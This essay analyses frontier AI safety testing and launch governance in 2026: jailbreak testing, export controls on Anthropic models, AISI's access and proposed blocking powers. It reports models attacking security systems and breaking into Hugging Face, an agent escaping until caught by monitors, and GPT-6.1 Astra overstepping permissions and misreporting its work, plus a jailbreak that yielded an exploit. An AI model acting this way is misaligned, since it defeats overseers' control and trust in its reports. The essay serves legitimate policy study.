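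Pre-launch testing of safeguards has since become more intensive. In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). OpenAI says that its staff and outside testers looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and that it fixed what they found. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company separates the outside testers' contribution from its own, so the public can't tell how much weaker the safeguards would have been without those testers.

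These repairs were mostly to safeguards, which a developer can often change without retraining the model. They are good evidence that developers act on findings when the fix is fairly easy, but much weaker evidence that they would do so when the fix would take a month of retraining.

### Early findings and late pressure

Supporters of early testing argue that a developer can act on an early finding more cheaply. A rival argument is that testers should concentrate on the last weeks, because pressure on the developer peaks when it has to decide whether to release. The first argument is easy to put into numbers:

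delay to the launch = time to repair and retest − time left before the launch (or zero, if that is negative)

Suppose a developer needs two weeks to repair and retest a filter, and six weeks to train an unwanted behavior out of a model and test the result. Anthropic needed roughly two weeks for a new Fable 5 filter in June 2026, but the six-week figure is invented.

| When the tester finds the fault | Delay for a filter fault | Delay for a training fault |
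|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before launch | none | none |
| 3 weeks before launch | none | 3 weeks |
| 1 week before launch | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| on the eve of launch | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |

A tester who reports a fault eight weeks before launch needs hardly any leverage, because the developer can fix it without delaying the launch. Fixing a training fault reported only a week before launch would mean a five-week delay, so the tester needs more leverage to get the developer to agree.

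Some repairs are only realistic early in development. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to work that ranged from pre-training to more careful grading during reinforcement learning, and nobody could redo all of that in the final week before launch. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the security systems around them instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, attacked in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

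AISI later found that, in AISI's own simulations, Astra attacked without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A developer can therefore respond to an early finding by training the model to pass one test, and still leave much of the problem in place. An early finding is also easy to put off, since the developer can promise to deal with it in the next round of training. A tester without access to the release candidate will never know whether the developer kept that promise.

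The argument for late pressure is right that a developer is most exposed just before release, when it has to publish its test results and defend its decision while customers and officials watch. But the pressure to launch is also greatest then, because the company has announced dates and its rivals may be about to release something better. The table also assumes that the developer wants to repair the fault. If it doesn't, eight weeks' notice helps very little without some way to require the repair.

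Outsiders have the least leverage before internal use, because there is no public launch to criticize and few of them know the model exists. OpenAI has an alignment evaluation that can block a model at this stage, but OpenAI runs it and makes the decision. Once the practice of embedding evaluators matures, Charnock and colleagues would let the evaluators' serious concerns go beyond the board to a government body if nobody else had resolved them. They also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and how. This wouldn't amount to a veto, but it would make a mid-training finding harder to forget.

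### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times between July and October 2026, for different reasons. News reports about these decisions are easy to confuse.

| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Known part played by outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and some larger runs for longer | the breach | METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident |
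| parts of Astra's development and its release, in August | OpenAI's assessment that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity | none in the decision, but AISI and Apollo Research tested the model before release |
| training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October | an agent's escape on 20 September | none, since OpenAI's own monitors detected it |
| the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September | OpenAI's internal tests | none named |

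OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the Astra delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a late finding that stopped a release. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex as early as October. Internal tests found that the model carried on beyond what users had asked for, sometimes acting without permission, and that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of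 safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that CNBC confirmed the decision a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Neither account mentions an outside tester. AISI's results on unsanctioned attacks came out at about the same time, but they concerned GPT-6 Astra, and nothing public connects them to the decision.

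So a developer can abandon a model at a very awkward moment, even over behavioural faults that a filter can't easily fix. But this was easier for OpenAI because it had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and had more models on the way. A company with only one new model to sell might have decided differently.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model became more capable than the company could control, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios.

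### How the US government changed two launches

The US government intervened in two launches in June 2026, once with a legal order and once with a request.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight less capable models it tried could write the same exploit. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the other side's much more serious account,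 in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own account isn't public, but if Anthropic's summary is fair, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified 18 days of export controls.

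This is the most forceful use of a finding on record, and it came after launch, when testers are supposed to have the least leverage. The Commerce Department had the leverage, not the testers. The government had also taken part in the pre-launch testing, so access alone was not enough to reveal this fault in time.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind before a launch. The Information reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

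CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted".

That may be legally correct, but the same government had forced Anthropic's models offline less than two weeks before it approached OpenAI. OpenAI would have had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The public record doesn't include what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, so the case is evidence of the government's leverage but doesn't show whether a finding can change a launch.

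There appears to be no public case in which an outside tester's finding alone made a developer postpone a launch. Some such delays may have gone unreported, since neither side would have much reason to announce them.

### How AISI lost access and regained it

AISI depends on others for access to models, and without access it has no findings that could change a launch. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that AISI wrote in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had the model.

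On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction, in which the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

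Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, points out that the Politico report came two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Both can be true if the US had finished its own review of Astra first. The request may also explain why AISI never got Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no reason.

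In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. AISI was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit described this as a reversal of US policy. Narayan did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. By 1 December AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which would have required OpenAI's help.

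Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's. A US-first rule that eventually gives AISI access could still leave it no time to test before launch. If American officials used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the developer launched the next day, AISI would receive a model that was already public.

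### What the law allows

| Place | Main instrument | Power to stop a model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14409 and export controls | the order gives none, but export controls can cut off foreign users | voluntary testing, with export controls already used once |
| European Union | AI Act | the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | no approval needed before launch |
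| Illinois | SB 315 | none through the audits | yearly audits by a third party |
| United Kingdom | voluntary agreements | none | ministers have not ruled out legislation |

Nothing in the frontier-model section of Executive Order 14409 authorises a mandatory licence or clearance, according to the clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. That is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing described by the White House official who disputed the "green light". The clause doesn't prevent Congress from creating such a requirement or affect the government's other powers.

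The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The department ended the directive with a letter stating that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A form of licensing therefore did apply to a frontier model for 18 days. But export law is an awkward tool for safety because it restricts who may use a model, not how dangerous the model may be. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept offering Americans a model with the same fault.

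Bills in Congress would mostly give officials more information. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers to explain how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials would then hear about problems during internal use, when outsiders now have almost no leverage, but these reporting duties would not give them the power to block a model's use or release.

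The European Union has the clearest legal power. Under the AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The postponements in July's Digital Omnibus amendment concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act treats separately.

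A developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to launch, so the Office's formal power matters most once a model is on the market. The threat of a recall could still make a developer take a finding seriously before launch, particularly if the finding is also in the safety report it must give the Office.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to hire an auditor every year. An unfavourable audit might embarrass a company or lead to enforcement, but it doesn't suspend a launch.

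British law does not require AI models to be tested. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, Narayan said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, eWeek reports, but also defended the voluntary system by pointing to AISI's access to recent models. The loss of access two months later weakened that defence. A law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would be harder to make an American company hand over a model that the US government wanted to keep in the country. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

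### Whether governments should be able to block a model

Anthropic supports a legal power to block releases, and repeated this even while protesting the Fable 5 directive. It objected to the process because the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it wanted a statutory procedure that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let officials "block or deter" a release that seriously threatened a catastrophe, but it also warns against overly broad powers.

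The main argument for such a power is that influence fails when fixing a problem is expensive. A company that finds a serious training fault a week before launch would itself pay for a delay, while much of the harm from launching might fall on other people.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in June that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, was milder. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's scheme resembled aviation regulation and would let a government block or reverse a release that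 failed.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* extended the idea to training in November. The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei does not want a general pause. The extension fills a gap, because a veto over launches would not stop a model like those that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

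The White House rejects the idea that a launch should need permission. Its official told Axios that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The White House is also concerned about competition with China. In June David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI and crypto czar, warned that limiting access to the best American models would undermine the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A US government veto would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. How strong this objection is depends on how long the delay lasts, since a few weeks would use up only part of a lead that AISI put at four to seven months over recent open models in cyber tests.

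Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in 2025. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than start-ups can. But the charge is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't settle whether the power would prevent harm. Lawmakers could answer much of the charge by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic.

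A more practical worry is that officials would block the wrong models. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, told Axios that developers could game a regulator's benchmarks. Officials could also act on a false alarm, as Anthropic believes they did with Fable 5. The US centre, with its small budget, would struggle to make such decisions quickly and well.

Some critics object most to the government's existing mix of requests and export orders. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime" and that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that it had no consistent rules. A statute that required written reasons, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal would meet these complaints better than the present system does, though it wouldn't satisfy Sacks, who objects to holding the models back at all.
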